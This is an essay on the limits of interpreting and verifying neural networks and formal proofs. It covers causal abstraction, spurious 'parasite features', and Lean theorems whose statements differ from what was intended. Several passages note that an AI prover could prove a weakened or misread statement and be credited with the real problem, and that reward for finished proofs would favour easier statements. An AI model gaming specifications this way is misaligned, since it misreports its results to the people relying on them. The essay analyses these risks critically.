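Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, which closely parallel certificates. Anyone can check a score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, but "language understanding" is a label for what the score measures. When programs outscored people on tests like this one, the press ran headlines saying that computers were better at reading or understanding language. Mitchell replies that the tests cover only very limited versions of those abilities, and that programs can often pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

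Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are becoming more common. They grant that such terms are often useful. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Kambhampati and colleagues object to one of them, "reasoning traces", the usual name for the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. They consider the name wishful and think it creates false confidence in what the models can do.

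McDermott's test is easy to run on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. If we rename the size direction G1, replace "copies" with G2 and write G3 for the maximum in the theorem, the bound is again unaffected.

Readers could work out some of the original names. The theorem has to define G3 as the number in the list that is at least as large as all the others, so anyone can tell that it means "maximum". Someone who looked at the vectors for G1 would see the attention scores rise with each number and would probably think of "size" again. Readers would also recover "copies", perhaps with an exception for the smallest numbers. But nobody who read only the renamed theorem, which covers lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, would expect the network to handle five numbers or the number 64, because those expectations came from the original names.

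A feature called "pathogen" would do worse. Its weights and the error bound of its replacement network would not suggest the word to anyone, though the texts that activate the feature might. The result of the test therefore depends on how much evidence you leave in place. The test shows whether a reader's confidence comes from the evidence or from the name. It can't show that a name is wrong, because readers won't be able to recover even an accurate name if the remaining evidence is too thin.

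### Turning a label into a predicate

One could reply that this is just sloppy labelling, which can be fixed by replacing a loose label with an exact predicate and proving that the component satisfies it. The result is a formalised label. If the reader takes it to mean exactly what the theorem states, the label and the theorem have the same consequences, so the surplus is empty.

This is a good reply for functional labels. If a network gets every input right, brute force can prove that it "outputs the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63", and that label has no surplus. Formalising a label can also expose a mistake. In one of Somani's experiments, a short program for tracking quotation marks agreed with a circuit on all the examples used to choose the program. The label "quote tracking" would probably have been kept if a solver had not then searched a larger set of inputs and found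 one where the two differ. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program gives a double quotation mark, as the label would lead anyone to expect, but the circuit gives a single quotation mark.

The drawback of an exact label is its length. For the network with a bound of 0.9531, it would have to be something like "outputs the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 on at least 95.31% of lists". People will shorten this to "computes the maximum", which again implies more than the theorem proves.

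A harder problem is that two descriptions can agree on every certified input and differ elsewhere. Suppose a network gets all 16,777,216 lists of four numbers right. Both "outputs the largest number" and "outputs the largest number if there are four, and the smallest if there are more" fit this result. A certificate that covers only lists of four gives no reason to prefer the first. Readers will prefer it because it is simpler, and they'll usually be right to, but that preference comes from their background knowledge rather than the proof.

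This can happen with real circuits. A solver found a short artificial input, outside Somani's list of prompts, on which the verified result fails. Somani published the counterexample to show where the claim stops holding. Earlier circuits extracted from the same model failed on some new prompts even in mild tests, where the new prompts were of the same general kind as those used for selection. A circuit for choosing closing brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second attempt, with 512 prompts for selection, got 255 of 256 new ones right.

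You can avoid the problem by writing the domain into the label and claiming nothing beyond it. But then the label doesn't help predict what the model will do on new inputs, which is a large part of why anyone wants an explanation. If the certified inputs are few enough to list, a table of answers would be just as informative about them. So a label that is useful for prediction will normally go beyond what the theorem proves, and the practical question is how much evidence supports the unproven part.

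Concepts with no agreed definition are the hardest to formalise. To prove that a feature represents deception, researchers might require it to be active exactly when the model's statement is false. That would include honest mistakes and leave out true statements chosen to mislead. They could instead require the statement to conflict with what a readout of the model's internal state indicates is true. This handles honest mistakes better, but it would count a fictional character's lies as deception and still leave out misleading true statements. A third definition could require the statement to make the listener's beliefs less accurate, but this would again include honest mistakes and would also require facts about the listener. Many people would say that deception requires an intention to mislead, and there is no agreed test for that in a network.

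Each of these definitions could in principle lead to a valid proof about a different feature. Three teams could then each announce a verified deception feature, and a reader who saw only the name could not tell which feature would detect a model that misleads people without saying anything false.

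## Whether formal structure fixes what a component means

An electronic gate might have two input wires and one output wire, each carrying a low or high voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high. Whether this is an AND gate depends on which voltage you read as true.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
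| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high stands for 1, and OR if high stands for 0. Now connect the inputs to two smoke detectors and the output to a siren. If a high voltage means smoke and turns on the siren, the siren sounds only when both detectors find smoke. If a low voltage means smoke and turns on the siren, one detector is enough. The table of voltages describes the gate completely, but you have to look at the detectors and the siren to tell which alarm you have.

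A formal explanation of a neural network describes how some states depend on others. Long before anyone described networks this way, philosophers argued about how much such a description can tell us about what the states mean.

### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science, that is, how its parts are related and not what they are like. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Suppose all you know is that some relation arranges three things in a chain. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, so you can arrange any three things in a chain by listing the right pairs, such as spoon before Mars, Mars before Tuesday, and spoon before Tuesday. So you know only that there are at least three things. To know more, you have to know which relation it is,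 and that goes beyond structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that any ordinary object implements any finite automaton, a machine that moves through a limited set of states by fixed rules. For example, suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock is in slightly different physical states $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$ at four successive moments. If we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B.

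David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. An object that implements the automaton would also have changed state correctly in circumstances that never arose. He found that this requirement was not enough, because any object containing a clock and a dial would still implement every automaton that takes no input. So he also required the automaton's state to have several parts, each matched to a separate part of the object, with the object's parts affecting one another as the automaton's rules specify.

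*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make this reply precise. Neural networks are well suited to this because researchers can overwrite any value inside a network and see what the network does next, whereas nobody can rerun a rock's history with one part changed.

### How the test works

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm is

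$$B_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad B_2=[x_3=x_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. They built a small network by hand in which $B_1$ is easy to find. One neuron holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and another holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, and the two are equal exactly when $x_1=x_2$. Checking whether they are equal therefore translates the neurons into $B_1$.

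This is an example of constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and no groups overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out why this requirement matters. Agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. In a network that had learned the matching task, researchers found no groups of neurons that worked. They did find the algorithm after rotating the space of activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons. An alignment map $\phi$ therefore usually begins with a reversible function that recombines a layer's activations into a new list of the same length, and researchers assign entries of this list to the variables. To test $B_2$, they do the following:

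1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations $h^b$ and $h^s$.
2. Compute $\phi(h^b)$ and $\phi(h^s)$.
3. Replace the entries for $B_2$ in the base list with those from the source list, which gives a mixed list $z$.
4. Put $\phi^{-1}(z)$ back into the network and let it finish.
5. Run the algorithm on the base input with $B_2$ set to its value on the source input, and compare the answers.

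If both pairs match in the base input, the algorithm answers "yes". If the second pair does not match in the source input, the swap changes $B_2$ from 1 to 0, and the network should now answer "no". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such tests in which the two answers agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[N(\phi^{-1}(z_i))=A_i\big].$$

Here $N$ gives the network's answer when it continues from the altered activations, and $A_i$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

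Researchers usually find $\phi$ by distributed alignment search, which trains the map to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on held-out inputs. Because training optimizes the map to make the proposed explanation succeed, a high score is little evidence for the explanation unless the map is constrained.

### With an unrestricted map, every algorithm fits

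Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how little it can mean. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost surely holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding.
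- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would lead to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because of the last condition, the theorem does not let you match a network that adds to an algorithm that multiplies, but the steps between input and output can differ. The algorithm in the earlier addition example computes $s=a+b$ and then adds $c$, but another algorithm could compute $t=b+c$ first and then add $a$. With 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 5, 4, 6 as the source, swapping in $s$ should give $9+3=12$, while swapping in $t$ should give $1+10=11$. Under the theorem's conditions, a network that adds three numbers can pass every test of the first algorithm using one map and every test of the second using another.

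The proof builds the algorithm into the map. Each input produces different activations, so the activations identify the input. Because a real number has infinitely many digits, $\phi$ can encode that identity in every entry of its list, and any entry can then supply the value of any variable. Swapping entries between inputs normally creates a list that no ordinary run of the network produces, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send that list anywhere without changing the network's normal behaviour. Whoever constructs the map can therefore work out what the algorithm would answer and send the list to activations that make the network give that answer. There are always enough unused activations, because the mixed lists are countable and uncountably many activations lead to each answer.

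Such a map is close to a lookup table. It resembles Putnam's definitions of A and B, but it passes the counterfactual tests that those definitions failed. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

The theorem only shows that the maps exist, and researchers have to learn theirs from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether the problem arises in practice. They trained small networks on the matching task and looked for $B_1$ and $B_2$ in each layer. With linear maps, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With more flexible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The flexible maps even reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights. However, an algorithm that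 begins by copying the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should complete the sentence with the recipient's name, "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. With flexible maps, randomly initialised models of every size tested reached an IIA of 100%.

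These models could not do the task at all, so the result extends beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. A perfect IIA is therefore not evidence that the network can do what the algorithm does, let alone that it does it in the same way.

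The obvious explanation is that the map had learned the task, and another experiment supports this. The IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the map's training sentences. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than finding a variable that the network uses for names in general.

### Many circuits and many readings of each

A component can have many consistent interpretations even without an elaborate map between the network and the explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without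 the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with all the activations, giving more than 45,000 readings in total.

One neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. It computes OR if you count everything above 0.25 as "true", and AND if you set the threshold at 0.75. Both readings are correct for every input, though the readings of later neurons have to fit the one you choose. Méloux and colleagues would have reported larger numbers if they had counted the swap of 0 and 1 that turned the AND gate into an OR gate, but they left it out because they considered it trivial.

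They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the same network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. These tests used groups of neurons directly, without first recombining their activations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

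These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, though a reader would probably give both the same name. The circuits also only had to match the network's output. But two different algorithms passed the intervention test in one network, which is a real conflict about what the network does. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so it is unknown whether language models allow as many readings. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simple explanations would settle which one is right, because it seems odd to dismiss a completely different account for having one extra node.

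Certifying a circuit doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Hadad and colleagues, whose certified circuits match a network throughout a region of inputs, give a toy example with six nodes. The network's output is the XOR of all six, written $\oplus$:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

A value combined with itself by XOR gives 0, so the duplicates cancel and the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ does the same by passing $x_2$ through. The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ combines $x_1$ with $x_1\oplus x_2$, which also gives $x_2$:

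| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_4$ | $v_2\oplus v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both circuits match the network exactly on every input, but people could interpret them differently. Suppose $x_1$ records whether a loan applicant is a woman and $x_2$ whether the applicant can afford the loan. Someone might label the first circuit "looks only at affordability", but would more naturally label the second "combines the applicant's sex with affordability, then corrects for sex". An auditor looking for discrimination might approve the first but would want to investigate the second.

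Hadad and colleagues use the example to distinguish kinds of minimal circuit. No faithful circuit is smaller than $\{v_1\}$, whereas $\{v_2,v_4\}$ is minimal only because removing any part of it leaves a circuit that is no longer faithful. A rule that always picks the smallest circuit would choose $\{v_1\}$, but being the smallest does not make the explanation it suggests true of the full network. Flipping any one of the six nodes flips the network's output, so the nodes that carry $x_1$ matter as much as the node that carries $x_2$.

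Hadad and colleagues can also apply a stricter test, certifying that a circuit keeps working when the excluded components take the values they would have on other inputs, not just when they are fixed at constants. On the MNIST digits, only 58% of the circuits found by setting excluded neurons to zero passed this test, while all the certified ones did. In the toy example, both short circuits pass as long as the excluded values all come from the same input, because those values still cancel. Letting each excluded node take its value from a different input removes the ambiguity but also rules out every short explanation, since only the full network and the network without $v_6$, which is always 0, pass.

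### What simpler maps leave open

Researchers most often respond to the theorem by allowing only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Rotations are a restricted kind of linear map. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found variables this way for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. They suggest this should work because later parts of a network can easily use information that is available through a weighted sum. The Pythia experiments also give linear maps some support. As the largest model learned to complete the sentences, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The IIA was sometimes higher than the accuracy, so these maps may also have learned a little of the task.

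The assumption that networks store information linearly is sometimes wrong. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way. A linear search would miss variables stored this way.

Linear maps can also find variables that the model does not contain. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8b, a language model that gets over 99% of these problems right. One hypothesis, from an earlier benchmark, is that such a model uses a "carry" variable, which is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If you swap in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, a model that uses this variable should answer 81.

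A map can produce this result by joining two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network. In a simplified version, let $u$ be a coordinate that is 1 for problems with a carry and 0 for the rest, but that the network doesn't use. Let $w$ be a coordinate that raises the answer by 10 for each unit it increases. Define

$$z_1=u,\qquad z_2=w-u.$$

This map is linear and reversible. Now replace $z_1$ with its value from the source problem and keep $z_2$. Undoing the map gives

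$$w_{\text{new}}=z_2+u_{\text{source}}=w_{\text{base}}+(u_{\text{source}}-u_{\text{base}}).$$

For the two sums above, $w$ falls by 1 and the answer falls from 91 to 81, as the carry algorithm predicts. The connection between $u$ and $w$ exists only in the map. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting variable a parasite feature.

They trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and it was highly accurate on held-out problems. They then removed the two directions the map relied on. The model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those two directions for its carries, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. With similar maps, the carry signal could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is inconsistent with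 any sensible theory of addition.

Another experiment made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". There is no reason to expect Pythia to contain such a rule. This grammar feature is too absurd to mislead anyone, but the carry feature looked plausible.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear parasite exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output strongly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, although in their experiments rotations could not align the carry variable. Linear maps therefore cannot fit every algorithm, but they can still connect a signal to an effect that the network never connects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that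 cannot magnify differences. This would probably exclude some parasites, because the proof for linear parasites relies on amplifying a signal until it changes the output. Even so, the paper notes that the alignment between two given models is not unique.

Parasites can be detected, but this requires evidence beyond IIA. Besides removing the directions, Sutter and colleagues moved activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded the output at each point. For a real feature, such as the one for singular and plural subjects, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the verb. For the two parasites, these directions were at right angles.

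### Anchoring the inputs and outputs

Someone who knows how the smoke detectors and siren work can tell which alarm they have. The same approach works for a network if we fix what its inputs and outputs mean. A language model's inputs and outputs are already tokens of text, so nobody can freely reinterpret "yes" as "no". Fixing these meanings also makes swaps of 0 and 1 inside the network harmless. In the matching task, for example, a variable that is 1 when two objects match carries the same information as one that is 1 when they differ.

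This settles what the network as a whole does on the inputs in question, but not how it divides up the computation, because the theorem on unrestricted maps already fixes the input variables as the network's actual inputs and the output variable as its top-scoring answer. In the addition example, everyone agrees that the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the output is 6, but the dispute over whether the network computes $a+b$ or $b+c$ remains.

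Anchoring also constrains some labels less than others. The label "adds the first two numbers" refers only to inputs and arithmetic, but "deception" has no agreed definition, so the anchors can't constrain it until someone decides which texts count as deceptive.

### The defence from prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a network does implement, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that an unrestricted map can align with it. The map gives real control, because you can use it to find the internal changes that will produce each result the algorithm predicts. They argue the theorem shows that implementing an algorithm isn't enough for the algorithm to be a good explanation. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen.

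They imagine a child who has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the variable we called "same" covered only a limited set of objects. Similarly, they argue that if the map relies on representations the network itself uses, the algorithm should carry over to new inputs, but with an artificial map it probably won't. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how language models handle changed versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

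This is the best of the replies, because it gives a reason for restricting maps that doesn't depend on information being stored linearly. It would have ruled out the Pythia map that failed on new names. But the carry parasite did well on held-out addition problems, so the new cases have to differ from the old ones in ways that could expose a false connection. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks, and to depend on what people want explained. An analyst therefore still has to choose the restrictions, and a producer who picks both the map and the test cases can influence which explanation passes.

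Even when an algorithm predicts well, more than one label can fit its components. Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a component represents a property: the component carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. Suppose $B_2$ meets these conditions in a network that compares drawings of faces, and every drawing is one of two pictures, a smiling face and a frowning face. The labels "same expression" and "same picture" then agree on every input and after every intervention, so the algorithm, the map and the IIA are identical under both. Showing the network two different people who are both smiling could distinguish the labels, but someone would first have to judge that both people are smiling.

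## Names and definitions inside a theorem statement

In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic (2026), the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and Claude gave some theorems names such as N1, P2 and WM2. You don't need to know what the names mean to trust the result, since Lean has checked every step. But someone does have to read the final statement, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. If the code defined "whole number" or the plus sign in an unusual way, Lean would have checked a proof of something else.

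People can even be wrong about a definition inside a proof without affecting the theorem. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, a theorem prover from Harmonic, turned it into Lean. After Lean had accepted the proof, the mathematicians noticed that a function $\phi$ in the draft did not work, because it sent different inputs to the same output. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had already replaced $\phi$ with a version that worked.

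Pollack (1997) separated two questions about a formal proof. The first is whether the proof follows the rules of the formal system, which a machine can check. The second is whether the statement means what people claim it means, which Pollack calls an informal question.

### Verification and validation

Engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that the specification matches what people meant. Lean only does verification.

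In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can verify a program, even in principle. His article, reprinted as *Program Verification* (2001), argues that a proof can cover an algorithm, which is abstract, but that a running program is a physical process, and we can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* describes the large and outraged response. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, objected that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

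Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter reply. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification $S$. If $S$ is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. So verification is possible, which refutes Fetzer's general claim, but the example also shows that a verified program may guarantee nothing of interest. Fetzer was right that a proof about an abstract program leaves out the machine. The rounding gap in Gross's proofs is a small example.

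Companies can also describe a specification too broadly. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), prompted by a bug in the system, explains that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of it. A customer who remembered only that SP1 Hypercube was "formally verified" would have expected those properties to cover more of the system.

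### A correct theorem that looks like another

Even a careful reader of the specification depends on how the software displays it. A proof assistant stores a formula as structured data and prints it as text. Kubota explains in a mailing-list post that a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. In *Pollack-inconsistency*, Wiedijk (2012) tested HOL Light, Isabelle and other proof assistants for failures of this property.

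Suppose a proof assistant allows any characters in a name, and someone defines a constant equal to 5 and names it `2 + 2`. The theorem that this constant equals 5 is correct, but the system prints it as `2 + 2 = 5`. You can detect the trick by feeding the printed line back into the system, which parses the plus sign as addition and produces a different, false statement.

Reading a printed formula back in and checking that it matches the original doesn't catch every error. If a system printed "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true", its formulas would pass the check and people would still misunderstand them.

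*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved something, points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever it means. It also warns that Lean lets users redefine the natural numbers and basic arithmetic, so a theorem can look like Fermat's but mean something different. In both cases Lean checks the proof correctly, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion from the name.

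### Proofs of the wrong statement

Honest mistakes in specifications are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, hosted by Google DeepMind, for people and AI systems to prove. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not have their intended meaning. In 48% of these, someone had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% overlooked how Lean treats a type or an operation. The Lean expression `1 / 2 * 2` equals 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, where Lean rounds `1 / 2` down to 0.

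One faulty definition, `HasOddCoeffs`, was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients and sets those above the highest power to 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true.

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, exposed an error of this kind in Erdős Problem 918. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them, and the number of colours needed so that no two linked points share one. The question is whether a graph with $\aleph_2$ points can need $\aleph_2$ colours when any $\aleph_1$ of its points need at most $\aleph_0$. ($\aleph_0$, $\aleph_1$ and $\aleph_2$ are the three smallest infinite sizes, in increasing order.) An internal draft said "exactly $\aleph_0$",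 and AlphaProof found a trivial solution. If $\aleph_0$ colours are enough for $\aleph_1$ points, then $\aleph_1$ of those points must share a colour. No two of them are linked, so on their own they need only one colour, not $\aleph_0$. The mistake came from the sources, since Erdős had written "at most" in a 1968 paper but not in one from 1969.

In Erdős Problem 728, the question itself was vague. It asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that

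$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)!, \qquad a,b>\varepsilon n, \qquad a+b>n+C\log n.$$

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the proof settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure Erdős had intended that version. The literal wording didn't resolve the question, because it has a trivial answer whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. If $a=b=n$, both products equal $n!\,n!$ and the last condition holds for any large $n$. The corrected statement in *Formal Conjectures* rules this out by also requiring $a+b$ to be below $n+C'\log n$. Forum users worked out which version was intended, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to upgrade the argument to prove that version, which settled the problem.

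A proof of a misstated theorem can still solve the intended problem. The Lean version of Problem 124 contained an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also holds without it.

In Problem 707, by contrast, a missing condition reversed the answer. A Sidon set is a set of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A perfect difference set modulo $v$ produces every non-zero remainder exactly once as a difference between two members. For example, the differences in $\{1,2,4\}$ give each of the remainders 1 to 6 once when $v=7$. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, disproved this with the counterexample $\{1,2,4,8,13\}$. They also noticed that the existing Lean statement allowed $v=0$.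 Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary arithmetic on the integers, where every finite Sidon set can be extended to an infinite perfect difference set. An AI system could therefore have proved the Lean statement and wrongly reported that Erdős's conjecture was true.

Alexeev and Mixon added the condition $v\neq 0$ and had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of more than 6,000 lines, which they call spaghetti code. They printed little besides the definitions and the final statement. In that extract, a comment labels the final theorem with the set $\{1,2,4,8,13\}$, but the theorem states only that the conjecture is false. They point out that readers can't tell from the extract which counterexample Lean verified.

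Review does not catch every unfaithful statement. A later audit of 100 solved or supporting statements from the first release of the *Formal Conjectures* benchmark found at least 14. Seven stated slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the most dangerous, because a system could prove one and get credit for the real problem.

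*LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions DeepMind's related finding that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and suggests that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A proof closes only part of the gap, because Lean would reject the solutions with bad arguments but accept a valid proof of a misread problem.

### What people read when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis

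On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

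They could do this so quickly because the part that needed human judgement was short and already existed. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, contains a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. For every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The remaining work was mostly mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code. Others wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This comparison guards against a copied name or a redefined symbol. Several independent programs then checked the proof. This was sensible because Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had used a Lean bug, since patched, to make a bogus proof look checked.

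Someone still has to trust the definition of $\zeta$ behind that one line. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) built the theory of $\zeta$ and related functions and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble there. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis follow from the new proof.

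The name of the companion result can mislead readers too. Alpöge's proof also covers the "generalized Riemann hypothesis", which according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) means the version for Dirichlet L-functions, not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

Readers have more to check when the prover also writes the specification. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), mathematicians gave AxiomProver, another AI system, a plain-language description of the conjecture and told it to "state and prove" the conjecture in Lean. It wrote the statement in one file and the proof in another. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to check that the statement matches the conjecture. If developers rewarded such a system only for finished proofs, training would favour statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

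### Making the trusted part smaller

The safest approach is to agree on the statement before anyone has a proof to defend. For example, the Lean proof of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture used a statement that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. OpenAI did the same for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, changing only technical details of the statement. Standard definitions also help, because many people have used them for other purposes and each use is a chance to notice a mistake.

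New definitions need tests, such as small lemmas that should be true if the definition is right. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* write such lemmas, which together with other supporting facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection. A lemma stating that $1+x$ has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty `HasOddCoeffs`. Alexeev and Mixon proved similar lemmas as consistency checks, though their main argument didn't need them.

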